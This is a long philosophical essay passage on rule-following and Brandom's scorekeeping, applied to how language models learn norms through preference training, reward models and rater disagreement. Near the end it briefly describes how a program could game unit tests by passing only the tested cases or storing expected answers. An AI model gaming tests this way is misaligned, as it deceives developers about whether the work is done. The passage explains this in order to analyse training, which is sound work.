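According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the skeptic's question may not be so easy to dismiss. The skeptic need only assume that something determines which uses of a word are correct, and can then ask what that is. Boghossian also thinks that a regress remains. He argues that to act on a rule, a person must infer what it requires in the case at hand, and that inferring is itself rule-following. Alexander Miller replies on McDowell's behalf that there is no such inference. A person can apply the rule directly because she has been trained in a custom of following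 rules of that kind, and philosophy cannot explain "training" and "custom" in more basic terms.

This stops the regress, but it doesn't provide a way to tell whether a newcomer has learned the custom or only its outward pattern. That question rarely comes up with children, but it is the main one with language models.

### Sellars on how a child gets in

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave a more detailed account of the newcomer, which deals with another regress. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would have to understand the rules before she could obey them, and to understand them she would already need a language.

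Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, avoids this by distinguishing rules about how someone should act (ought-to-dos) from rules about how something should be (ought-to-bes). An ought-to-be can apply even to things that cannot act on rules. Clocks, for instance, ought to strike on the hour. A clock can't obey this rule, but its owner can make it conform by winding it.

Suppose Nora is one year old and her parents are teaching her the word "red". They think that children ought to call red things red, so they conclude that they ought to point at tomatoes, smile when she gets it right, and say "no, that's orange" when she doesn't. The parents are acting on an ought-to-do, while Nora is only making a noise like "reh" and getting a smile. Sellars compares the process to the natural selection that produced the so-called language of bees, except that parents select on purpose.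 At this stage people call her noises words "only by courtesy and anticipation".

By the age of three, Nora says "This is red" when she sees a tomato. She goes from "It's red all over" to "It isn't green", and she says "I'll have the red one" and takes it. Sellars thinks that every language needs these three kinds of pattern: responses to things, moves from one sentence to another, and actions that carry out what someone has said. He gives most weight to combinations that speakers avoid, such as calling a ball red all over and green all over. Nora is now *saying* that things are red, although she could not state any rule for the word.

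At five she tells her little brother that his orange isn't red, and she corrects herself when she calls a plum red. She is now acting on rules about how people ought to speak, and applying them to her own speech. Sellars says that a learner who can do this has become a full member of the linguistic community. In time she may propose new standards, for example that maroon shouldn't count as red.

Even an adult who says "This is red" is not obeying a rule. Sellars contrasts Jones, who goes straight from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men", with Smith, who reasons that because he is entitled to the first sentence he is entitled to the second, and then states both. Only Jones infers the second sentence from the first, while Smith reasons about what he may say. Fluent speakers mostly do what Jones does, which is another case of grasping a rule without interpreting it.

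The account relies on parents who can already talk, so it explains how a practice continues but not how the first one began. It also makes the norms depend on the trainers. Without the parents' view of how Nora ought to speak, her early "reh" would be just a regularity, and Brandom, who built on Sellars, argues that regularities alone never amount to norms.

### The same stages in a language model

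| Nora and "red" | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Her parents act on a view of how she ought to speak | Developers decide how the model ought to respond, and choose its training accordingly |
| Smiles and corrections shape her noises | Pre-training and preference training adjust the weights |
| She calls tomatoes red, draws inferences and takes the red one | The model labels pictures, draws inferences and operates software |
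| She corrects her brother and herself | The model marks other people's work and revises its own |

The first row fits pre-training badly. During pre-training the target is whatever people wrote, mistakes included, so a network that predicts text well should predict "definately" from a writer who spells it that way. By contrast, Nora's parents wouldn't smile at her for copying the boy next door when he calls an orange red. The developers' view of how the model should respond comes in mostly with later training. Whether that training initiates the model into a practice depends on what the human and automated graders contribute.

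Pre-training text does resemble Nora's upbringing in being full of talk about language, such as dictionaries, marked essays and arguments over whether a tomato is a fruit. Sellars held that children make uneven progress on all parts of a language at once, rather than learning words for things first and words for words later. The same is presumably true of a model.

Williams would give the most weight to the top of the table. Adults generously treated Nora's noises as speech for months, but no one did this for a language model, which is already fluent by the time ordinary users talk to it. For Malcolm and Bloor, the deciding question is whether the group treats the model's judgments as part of the agreement the group relies on. Baker and Hacker would emphasize the last row, where a speaker uses the rule as a standard. They still need not admit a model, since Wittgenstein says that only a living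 human being, or what behaves like one, can see or be conscious. Sellars requires the third row for saying something and the last for full membership. McDowell could accept every row and still deny that together they amount to understanding, because a description can fit all of them without mentioning what anything means.

### Conforming and taking part

The computational linguist David Schlangen applied Sellars's ideas to language models in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), before ChatGPT existed. He addressed the problem of grounding, or how a system's words come to be about anything. The usual proposal was to train models on pictures and video as well as text. Schlangen argued that this would leave out what matters most, which is that speakers treat their ways of talking as standards, and can demand, offer and dispute reasons for them.

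Schlangen distinguishes norm conformance from norm participation, using the example "There is a tiger." A program that captions photographs produces the word "tiger" when a picture has certain features, and if it is accurate it conforms to a norm. A person who says the same thing participates in the norm. She *ought* to say it only if there is a tiger, and she owes other people something if there isn't. She is also committed to there being a mammal. Someone might tell her that it is a leopard, because tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and she can accept this or argue.

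Participation of this kind is very common. Schlangen cites a study of children aged 12 to 18 months in which about half of their attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair, meaning that someone had to sort out a misunderstanding. Another study, of speakers of many languages, found an attempt at repair about every 1.4 minutes. Disputes over a word occasionally reach court, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

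Schlangen argues that greater accuracy would not remove a system's need for repair, because accuracy presupposes a single correct set of norms, which most words do not have. For example, no list of labeled photographs could settle which plants are weeds, because gardeners legitimately disagree.

In 2022 he thought that language systems could only conform. When he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which of two objects in front of the screen was green, it repeated its earlier description of green. He admits that the test was unfair, since the model could not see the objects. He thought that a system would come closer to meaningful language if it kept a coherent set of norms, used them to explain itself and responded to correction. Models in 2026 do much of this. They produce reasons and clarifying questions, and sometimes keep to an answer that a user disputes.

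The fact that an ability came from training does not show that it is fake. A skeptic might say that models only conform to the rules for justifying what they say, rather than follow them, because developers trained models to produce the sort of text that people produce when they justify themselves. But this argument would exclude Nora too, because on Sellars's account she learned to talk about talk through training, just as she learned to talk about tomatoes.

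A better test is whether the reasons make any difference to what the speaker does next. If Nora says that a ball is red because it is the color of a tomato, she has to call other tomato-colored things red as well, or take back her reason. Reasons that fail this test are like Wittgenstein's wheel that turns though nothing else moves with it. Models have a mixed record on this test. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often failed to apply a formula that it had just written correctly. Stronger models do better, but a correction that a model accepts one day may be lost the next unless it is in the text the model is given or in a saved memory. Nora, by contrast, remembers the correction about the orange and passes it on to her brother.

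But requiring a speaker's reasons to describe the process that produced the words would be too strict. Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how, and he is reluctant to say that they don't calculate. Schlangen likewise says he is describing the reasons a speaker can give afterwards, not a process. So Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 does not disqualify the model.

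In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) add a condition that Schlangen leaves out. They define a symbol as the rendering of a social norm, and hold that a machine must learn what symbols mean by dealing with others who use them, whether people or machines, in situations that matter to its own goals. If the designers fix the meanings in advance, the symbols mean something only to the designers. Nora says "juice" because she wants juice. A model working as an agent does pursue a goal, such as getting a program to run, and the word "error" in a log affects what it does next, but the program is usually something that somebody else wanted.

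Schlangen gives a different reason to be wary of even a well-behaved system. He writes that it cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, so the organization that deploys it must take responsibility for its apparent commitments. Better explanations and a longer memory would not obviously change this, because the objection depends on what obligations a speaker has to others after making a claim, and on who keeps track of them.

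## Brandom's scorekeeping: how commitments and entitlements are assigned

The American philosopher Robert Brandom put scorekeeping at the center of his theory of language. His main work, *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes conversation as a game in which every player keeps score on every other. The score records each player's commitments, which are what they have to answer for, and their entitlements, which are what they have a right to claim. Brandom came to this view after rejecting two simpler accounts of what a norm is.

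### Neither rules nor habits

Regulism is the view that every norm is an explicit rule, so an act is correct if it fits a rule someone has laid down. This view leads to Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations, because each rule would need a further rule for applying it. *Making it Implicit* (Hattiangadi 2003) quotes Brandom's conclusion that explicit rules depend on a more basic kind of correctness, implicit in what people do. For example, people can stand too close to a stranger in an elevator, and the stranger moves away, even though nobody has written down the right distance.

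Regularism is the view that norms are just regularities in behavior. Suppose the men of a village have always taken their hats off in church. "Hats come off in church" describes what they have done, but so does "hats come off in church until the end of 2027". If a man keeps his hat on in church in January 2028, he breaks the first pattern and fits the second. Whatever he does will fit some pattern that also fits the past behavior. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to get a desired result. Quus is a pattern of this kind.

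Brandom does not think the villagers' dispositions can pick out the right pattern, and he repeats Kripke's objection that dispositions leave no room for mistakes. Hattiangadi considers this objection too quick, and it does not work against dispositionalists like Warren, who exclude a speaker's careless answers.

### Attitudes and statuses

Brandom instead looks at how people treat one another's behavior. In an example from *Making It Explicit*, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they show the right kind of leaf, and the others beat anyone who enters without one. By beating him, they treat his entry as incorrect, which they can do even if they have no words. They could also punish him painlessly by barring him from the next festival, so that he loses one entitlement because he acted without another.

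Brandom distinguishes the normative attitude of treating someone as committed or entitled from the normative status of being committed or entitled. His central claim is that attitudes institute statuses, so there were no commitments or entitlements until creatures began treating one another as having them.

Brandom takes attributing a commitment as basic, and explains undertaking one as doing something that makes it proper for others to attribute it. To acknowledge a commitment is to treat oneself as bound by it, and people often undertake commitments that they do not acknowledge. In Brandom's example, a man who accepted a shilling from a British recruiting officer had enlisted, even if he was drunk or thought the shilling was a gift.

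The hut has norms, but nobody there asserts anything. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom (2015) reserves the name "discursive" for practices in which some performances count as assertions, which people can offer as reasons and can be asked to give reasons for. A parrot that squawks "That's red!" at red things makes no assertion, because the squawk doesn't commit it to the thing's being colored and nobody can ask it for reasons.

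### What follows from what

An assertion matters because of what follows from it. Brandom describes three relations between claims and defines each by its effect on commitments and entitlements.

Some inferences preserve commitment. Suppose a scorekeeper believes that every yacht in the harbor is a sloop, and a woman says that the *John B.*, a yacht, is in the harbor. The scorekeeper will treat her as committed to the claim that it is a sloop, "whether she knows it or not".

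Other inferences preserve only entitlement. A red sky at sunset entitles a sailor to say tomorrow will be fine, but it does not commit him to saying so, since he may also have noticed the barometer falling.

Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. If a man tells his boss that he will be in the office all day tomorrow, and tells his sister that he will drive her to the airport that afternoon, he is committed to both claims but isn't entitled to either.

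Brandom derives commitment from incompatibility. Everything incompatible with being a vertebrate, such as being a squid, is also incompatible with being a mammal. Suppose someone says that her pet, Otto, is a mammal. She must answer any proper challenge to that claim, and a challenge is an assertion incompatible with it. Every challenge to "Otto is a vertebrate" is therefore also a challenge to "Otto is a mammal", so she already has to answer it, just as she would if she had called Otto a vertebrate. Brandom gives a parallel argument about what her claim authorizes others to say, and concludes that she is committed to Otto's being a vertebrate.

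Brandom wants to explain entailment, and meaning generally, by speakers' obligations to one another. Philosophers would normally say instead that a speaker is committed to a second claim because her first claim entails it. On Brandom's view, the content of a sentence is roughly how asserting it changes the score.

### Scoring an assertion

Labinaz (2018), in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, lists the steps. When a speaker asserts something, a scorekeeper:

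1. adds the claim to the speaker's commitments;
2. adds whatever follows from it, together with the speaker's other commitments;
3. checks whether the new commitments cost the speaker any earlier entitlements;
4. adds entitlements to whatever the speaker's entitled claims support;
5. judges whether the speaker is entitled to the new claim.

A competent speaker is entitled to her claims by default, so listeners usually don't have to work out whether she is. If she says that the pen is on the kitchen table and nobody objects, she and her listeners may go on to say that there is a table in the kitchen. Without this default, conversation could hardly start, because every claim would need a reason before anyone could rely on it, and that reason would be another claim that needed a reason.

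By asserting something, a speaker gives her listeners permission to repeat it and takes on responsibility for defending it. If someone challenges a listener who has repeated the claim, the listener can defer to the speaker. To challenge the claim properly, a person must assert something incompatible with it and be at least as entitled to that assertion as the speaker is to hers. She doesn't have to answer a challenger who also contradicts himself.

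A proper challenge suspends the speaker's entitlement. She can get it back by giving a reason, deferring to someone else who made the claim, or pointing out that she saw the thing herself. If she can do none of these, she is still committed to what she said, but her saying it no longer entitles anyone else to repeat it. Brandom adds no further penalty. She can also take the claim back, which removes the commitment along with whatever followed from it and may restore her entitlement to claims that it had ruled out.

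Commitments to act work similarly. Someone who says "I'll bring a vegetarian soup" is committed to making something true, whereas someone who says "The soup is vegetarian" is committed to something being true already. If a scorekeeper considers the cook reliable, her commitment gives him a reason to believe there will be soup.

The rules work best for flat assertions. Labinaz collected newspaper sentences that begin with phrases such as "Perhaps", "I guess" and "I firmly believe", and argues that Brandom's score cannot record that some of these speakers have committed themselves less than others. Brandom does call his model an artificial idealization. It seems a more elaborate score could record that someone who only guessed owes a weaker defense, but Brandom did not work one out.

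### A pot of soup

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest kind of score as a list of the claims a player is committed to, with a star beside each one the player is also entitled to. The table below uses this notation to score a short conversation. Maya has brought soup to a party, and Leo and Ruth are both keeping score on her. Ruth knows that Worcestershire sauce traditionally contains anchovies, but Leo and Maya don't.

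| What happens | Leo's score for Maya | Ruth's score for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Maya says that the soup is vegetarian. | vegetarian ★<br>no chicken in it ★ | vegetarian ★<br>no chicken in it ★ |
| Leo says that he saw her pour in chicken stock. | vegetarian<br>no chicken in it | vegetarian<br>no chicken in it |
| Maya reads out the label on the carton: "chicken flavor, contains no meat or fish". | vegetarian ★<br>no chicken in it ★ | vegetarian ★<br>no chicken in it ★ |
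| Maya mentions that she also put in some Worcestershire sauce. | vegetarian ★<br>no chicken in it ★<br>Worcestershire sauce in it ★ | vegetarian<br>no chicken in it ★<br>Worcestershire sauce in it<br>anchovies in it |

Leo's remark is a proper challenge, since he was standing next to her and saw the carton. Maya answers it by deferring to the manufacturer. If Leo still had doubts about the stock, he would have to take them up with the company. (Leo's own score changes too, because he had committed himself to its being chicken stock and now ought to take that back.)

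The two scores differ only after Maya's last remark. Ruth takes Maya to be committed to the claim that the soup contains anchovies, though Maya has not acknowledged this. Because that claim is incompatible with the soup's being vegetarian, Ruth removes the stars from both "vegetarian" and "Worcestershire sauce in it".

Maya loses the second star even though she watched herself pour the sauce. This seems harsh, but Brandom accepts a similar result in his own example. A microbiologist infers from a patient's symptoms that the bacteria are *E. coli*, which do not hold a certain purple stain, and then sees them turn purple on the slide. She is entitled to neither conclusion until she has resolved the conflict. She might have misread the symptoms or misapplied the stain, and the meanings of her words do not determine which. Likewise, the rules require only that Maya give something up. Anyone who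 knows about the sauce will expect her to give up "vegetarian".

The difference between the scores has practical consequences. Suppose Leo tells Sam, who doesn't eat fish, that the soup is vegetarian. By Leo's score, he is entitled to say this, and he can refer Sam to Maya if Sam questions it. By Ruth's score, Maya had no entitlement to pass on, so Ruth should say something before Sam eats the soup.

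### No official score

Brandom took the idea of scorekeeping from David Lewis, who compared conversation to baseball, where there is one score for the whole game. In Brandom's version, as Labinaz explains, each participant keeps a score for each of the others, and the scores need not match. Brandom does not add an official scorer, because what a claim commits someone to depends on what else is true, and people disagree about that. Someone trying to settle whether Maya was committed to anchovies would have to find out what is in the sauce, and would then be a third scorekeeper with better information.

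Brandom denies that being committed is nothing more than being taken to be committed by someone. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what Maya acknowledges from what she has actually undertaken, and uses the scorekeeper's own beliefs to work out the latter. Ruth therefore thinks Leo has got Maya's commitments wrong, and doesn't regard his score as a legitimate alternative to hers. She can also decide that her own score was wrong. If it turns out that Maya used a vegan brand, Ruth will say that Maya was never committed to anchovies, not that the commitment lapsed when Ruth read the bottle.

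Everyone at the party can be wrong in the same way. If none of the guests had known about the anchovies, every score would have left them out, but a guest who looked at the bottle the next morning could still say that Maya had been committed all along to there being fish in the soup. The rules help to separate what is true from what everyone believes, because anchovies in the pot are incompatible with "there is no fish in the soup" but not with "everyone thinks there is no fish in the soup."

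This improves on Kripke's account, which had trouble with errors shared by a whole community. Brandom gives the majority no special authority. He objects to theories that treat the community as one large judge, and he builds his own theory from individuals who keep score on one another. But a critic can still ask what makes Ruth's score the right one. Kiesselbach's *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* quotes a passage in which Brandom says that statuses depend on which attitudes it would be *proper* to adopt, and cannot be reduced to the attitudes people actually adopt. So Maya is committed to anchovies if it would be correct to attribute that commitment to her, whether or not anyone does.

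### Who corrects the attitudes?

The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected in 1997 that this explains nothing. A painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if experts who attribute it to Vermeer do so correctly, but no one could use this to find out what makes a painting a Vermeer. Brandom set out to explain correctness in terms of attitudes, but his explanation now seems to depend on those attitudes being correct.

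Hattiangadi tests Brandom's account by imagining two creatures, John and Emma, in a community that does not yet have thoughts or language. John points at something and makes the sounds "That's red". Emma, as scorekeeper, becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. Later she hits him. She might be punishing him for breaking a commitment to the thing's not being blue, or to its not being "grue", a color word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue ones afterwards. Emma cannot settle which by thinking about it, because the account is supposed to explain thinking. Her dispositions to punish don't settle it either, because they fit both commitments. If we add that she punishes *correctly* only when she follows the rules for "red" and "blue", we have to explain what it is for her to grasp those rules correctly, and the regress begins again.

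Hattiangadi considers three ways out and rejects each. If Emma simply detects John's commitments, as she detects his height, then the commitments existed before anyone's attitudes, but Brandom says that we create them. If we, the narrators, supply the norms when we describe Emma as attributing one commitment and not another, we reverse Brandom's order of explanation, in which wordless practices come before descriptions of them. The third possibility is that Brandom takes norms for granted and describes what can be built from them. Hattiangadi agrees that most of the book does this, but replies that he then cannot also claim to have solved Wittgenstein's problem. She concludes that his theory is a sophisticated dispositionalism, and that its supporters would do better to defend dispositions openly.

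Kiesselbach defends Brandom with the example of paper money, which Bloor also compared to rules. He defines valuing a euro note as being disposed to exchange it for goods. Once people generally value the note, it has value, and anyone who then stops valuing it is making a mistake. He argues that this circle is harmless because it is in the economy, not in the explanation. The theorist takes part in the economy too. If an economist sincerely says that a note is worth one loaf of bread while everyone else thinks it is worth two, people will hurry to buy her notes for a loaf each, even if she replies that she was only theorizing.

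He thinks meaning works the same way. A customer orders water and gets tea, and the puzzled waiter says that this *is* water. When the customer replies that "water" means clear H2O, she is describing how people use the word and also getting the waiter to use it that way with her. Similarly, Brandom says at the end of *Making It Explicit* that anyone who theorizes about these practices is already taking part in them.

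Hattiangadi remarks that attitudes can explain money because people already have thoughts about it, whereas Brandom has to explain how thoughts get their content. Kiesselbach could answer that valuing a note, as he defines it, requires only a disposition to trade. But a disposition to trade notes for bread also fits a pattern in which the notes become worthless next March, so the gerrymandering objection applies to it too.

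The defense shows that attitudes and statuses can support each other among creatures who already have both, but not how creatures with neither could have acquired them. Brandom has not clearly given up on explaining that. In his 1997 reply to critics, he still held that our ancestors, before they could talk, treated one another's acts as incorrect by hitting each other with sticks.

If Brandom is right that the theorist is always a participant, an observer can find out whether strangers make assertions only by starting to keep score on them and seeing whether conversation is possible, not by watching from a neutral position. Brandom thinks conversation will be possible if the strangers' practices have six features: the three relations between claims, observation, intentional action, and testimony that passes on entitlement. He explicitly allows that a community of extraterrestrials or digital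 computers might have these features.

### What a commitment demands

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that they can't correspond in this way. Anyone who is obliged to do something is permitted to do it, but Brandom's speakers are often committed to things they are not entitled to, as Maya is. Laurier also gives the example of a man who has said that he will kill his neighbor. In Brandom's sense he is committed to doing it, but he has no obligation to do it and, it seems, no reason to either. So it is unclear what is normative about being committed.

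Another of Laurier's arguments is less convincing. Brandom suggests that we might define being committed to doing something as not being entitled not to do it. Laurier objects that someone with incompatible commitments could then never be entitled to either of them, although Brandom had allowed that they could be. But Brandom later accepts that such a person is entitled to neither.

A fairly natural answer to the example of the neighbor is that the man owes it to others to go through with the killing or take back what he said, and he should obviously take it back. If he does neither, other people may reasonably ask him what he meant. That is a demand on him, even though it isn't an obligation to kill anyone. (Promises are stricter, since the recipient usually has to release the speaker.) This is close to the everyday idea of being answerable for what one has said, and it does not require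 commitment to mean the same thing as obligation.

Laurier's deeper worry is that Brandom's account of the relations between commitments leaves out reasons. Brandom says that one claim entails another if nobody can be committed to the first without being committed to the second. But a relation of this form need not be normative, since nobody can be in Paris without being in France either. Inference is normative, because it can be good or bad and its premises are supposed to be reasons for its conclusion.

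Laurier proposes to connect entitlements with acknowledgments instead. Someone who reasons that the sky is red and therefore not blue takes its being red as a reason to acknowledge that it isn't blue. This brings reasons back into the account, but acknowledging something is an act that already has content, and content is what Brandom wanted to explain.

### Does the score explain the meaning?

One of Brandom's reasons for basing his theory of meaning on inference is that inferring is something people do, so the theory is well placed to connect what words mean with how people use them. MacFarlane replies that asserting is also something people do, and that truth is a standard for assertions. A theory that explains meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true can therefore be connected to use just as directly. Donald Davidson held such a theory and also thought that facts about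 meaning depend only on facts about how people speak and act.

MacFarlane adds that Brandom's three relations are really rules for updating a score, not rules for inferring. When Maya learns about the anchovies, she should stop calling her soup vegetarian, not infer that her vegetarian soup has fish in it. The score also does not record how anyone arrived at a claim. In MacFarlane's example, Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, answers that it's a Winesap and it's red. If the scorekeeper accepts this as a good reason, Tom gets his entitlement back, whether or not he had reasoned from the color or even thinks that color has anything to do with ripeness.

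If Brandom's theory starts from something people do, it starts from scorekeeping. That would be enough for Brandom if we could understand scorekeeping without already understanding meaning, but MacFarlane doubts that Brandom has shown we can. Ruth could not have worked out what Maya was committed to without knowing that a vegetarian soup has no fish in it. Brandom would reply that knowing this consists in being able to keep score properly, but that again raises the question of what makes a way of keeping score proper.

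Someone who wants to know only whether a speaker is answerable for a claim can leave that question open. Ruth and Leo can find out who owes whom an explanation about the soup without a theory of how "vegetarian" got its meaning. Because the score leaves out how a speaker arrived at a claim, Tom's remark about the Winesap would count in his favor even if he had only guessed that the apple was ripe. But if someone asked him how he had known and he said he had gone by the color, he would be making a second claim, about himself, that he was not entitled to.

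## Raters and graders: how assessment enters a model's training

Ruth and Leo kept score on Maya while she was in the room, so she could answer them. The people who rate a language model's replies during preference training also keep a kind of score, but training uses their judgments to change the model's weights, without giving the model a chance to answer.

### From a choice to an update

Suppose that during training the model receives the café owner's budget, in which the rent exceeds the expected revenue, and produces two replies. Reply A points out the problem, while reply B calls the budget a promising start. A rater reads both, consults the developer's written guidelines, which might ask for helpful, truthful and harmless replies, and picks A.

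No company can pay people to read every reply that a model produces in training. Developers therefore use the raters' choices to build a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical method for ranking competitors by the results of their matches, converts two scores into a prediction about the rater:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

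Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Suppose the reward model starts by giving A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.2. The gap is −0.8, and the formula gives a 31 percent chance that the rater will pick A. She picks A, so the prediction was poor. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024) sets out the usual measure of the error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. Here it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. An automatic procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the average error over all the comparisons. If this reverses the two scores, the predicted chance of A rises to 69 percent and the error falls to 0.37.

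The developers then turn to the language model itself. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the procedure adjusts the language model's weights to increase this quantity:

expected reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage. The developers choose β, which sets the size of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, the model might produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

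If A and B were the only possible replies, the best solution would multiply the odds of A against B by e^(0.8/β). A model that began with a 20 percent chance of giving the warning would end with a 55 percent chance if β were 0.5, and a 93 percent chance if β were 0.2. In both cases, the training uses the rater's verdict only to make the warning more likely.

### What the score leaves out

One rater might pick reply A because it is honest, another because it is shorter, and a third because of his own experience of losing money on a café. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the data typically consist of the prompt, the replies and a label for the preferred one, so these three raters would produce the same data. Some developers also ask raters for their reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a public data set that includes raters' written justifications,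 which its makers believed was the first of its general kind.

Without the reason, the choice of A fits "warn people when their plans are bad", but also "discourage people from opening cafés" and "mention the rent". More comparisons will eliminate some of these rules but leave others, just as more sums below 57 could not eliminate quus. Developers encounter this problem in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists as a common error in preference data that longer answers look more helpful to raters. If raters have guidelines to choose helpful answers but also favor long ones, the reward model may learn to reward something like "helpful or long".

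The model also has no chance to reply. Suppose the rater misreads the café's monthly revenue as weekly and picks B. The model cannot point to the word "monthly" in the budget, whereas Maya, when Leo challenged her about the chicken stock, got her entitlement back by reading out the label on the carton. Nobody asks the model to defend the warning or take it back, and the update makes the warning less likely. Models do have a small say in the standard itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. But this does not let a model answer a particular verdict.

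Finally, the score doesn't show whether raters disagree. If seven raters out of ten prefer A, the formula fits best with a gap of ln(7/3), about 0.85. The other three may firmly believe that the warning is the worse reply, but the same gap would fit equally well if all ten were undecided and each picked A 70 percent of the time.

### How often raters agree

Statisticians measure agreement on scales where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than by chance. The table covers four public data sets for training reward models. Three come from one series: *HelpSteer2* (2024), HelpSteer2-Preference and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyzed the fourth, MultiPref, and reexamined the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. The last two rows come from studies of narrower tasks. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared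 replies in dementia care, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The studies used slightly different statistics, so small differences in agreement between them mean little.

| What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness, first ratings | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness, after quality review | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences worked out from individual ratings | 0.39 |
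| MultiPref, preferences from individual ratings | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after removing outliers | 0.84 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, after similar filtering | above 0.8 |
| Replies in dementia care | 0.52 |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.12 |

The high figures come from data sets that had already been filtered to remove much of the disagreement. HelpSteer2-Preference includes only the three most similar ratings of each pair and excludes pairs on which those ratings still differed widely. This filtering may well produce a better reward model, but the resulting figures are a poor measure of how much people agree. When people judged persuasiveness, any two of them agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement is much higher when one reply is clearly better, and in the dementia study it rose to 0.78 on the easier comparisons.

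Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One rater saw a model answer "Hello" with an offer of help three times, and scored the answers 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another, rating how harmful requests were, gave 100 to a request about sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. In the two data sets they examined, 20 and 36 percent of these matched pairs had scores at least 15 points apart.

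The raters' inconsistency was more than random noise. The more consistent raters judged requests to be about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained without those raters would be better.

Wittgenstein thought there would be no such thing as measuring if people kept getting different lengths for the same table. Scoring a greeting out of 100 is close to that, because people have no shared practice of doing it, and the rater had no standard that a model could learn. Preference training can pass on a shared standard only where raters have one. They plainly have one for many replies, hopefully including replies about cafés that cannot pay their rent.

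Developers can handle disagreement among raters in other ways than discarding it or taking a majority vote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each rater a number for how closely their choices follow the common scale. This reduces the influence of careless raters, but a careful rater with unusual values would look careless too. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to predict the distribution of human verdicts, such as 70 to 30, instead of the majority's choice. This preserves the split, but somebody still has to decide what the model should say to the café owner.

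### Whose community?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater can have in preference training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider. She may provide evidence, either about the facts or about what the public thinks. Or she may have authority to decide as a member of a representative group. When she and the designers disagree, designers who only wanted her to extend their judgment can overrule her, but if she is there to represent the public, overruling her defeats the purpose.

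OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a clear case of extension. Coyne quotes the researchers as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and generally turned away applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. For a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, though they also discussed hard cases with the raters.

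In Kripke's example, a teacher calls a child's answer right because the teacher would give the same answer. A rater who follows guidelines may have to prefer a reply she would never give herself, like an examiner using someone else's marking scheme. The community whose agreement counts is then mostly the company, and the raters are its staff. A model can meet the company's standards fully and still give answers its users think are wrong. Coyne also warns about companies that present raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public while keeping the final say, because they seem to hand over responsibility for decisions they are still making.

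A representative group might not agree on a single answer either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a question were acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 questions. The paper gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. For 79 percent of the questions, two or more answers each had approval from at least two of the three people. In those cases, training toward a single winner would discard an answer that a majority found acceptable.

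That figure is less striking than it looks, because the participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of the questions would have come out the same way. The written explanations are better evidence, since they gave coherent local or practical grounds for some of the discarded answers. A reward model could also give 1957 and 1963 equally high scores, but the model could not learn from those scores alone that each year answers a different question.

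### Tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, developers do not need raters. If a model has to write a program that sorts lists, developers can check it with unit tests, which are short programs that test other programs. One test might give the model's program the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The model gets a reward if and only if its program passes all the tests. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by rules that people fixed in advance. No person judges the individual program or proof, so the result does not depend on a rater's mood or preference for long answers.

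People still make judgments, but they make them earlier. Someone chooses the tests, and because the number of tests is finite, a quus-like program can pass them all. It might sort every list of up to 1,000 items correctly and scramble longer ones, or it might store the expected answers. A proof checker avoids this problem because it examines every step, and a general proof covers every case. But someone has to translate the theorem into the checker's language, and if the translation is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

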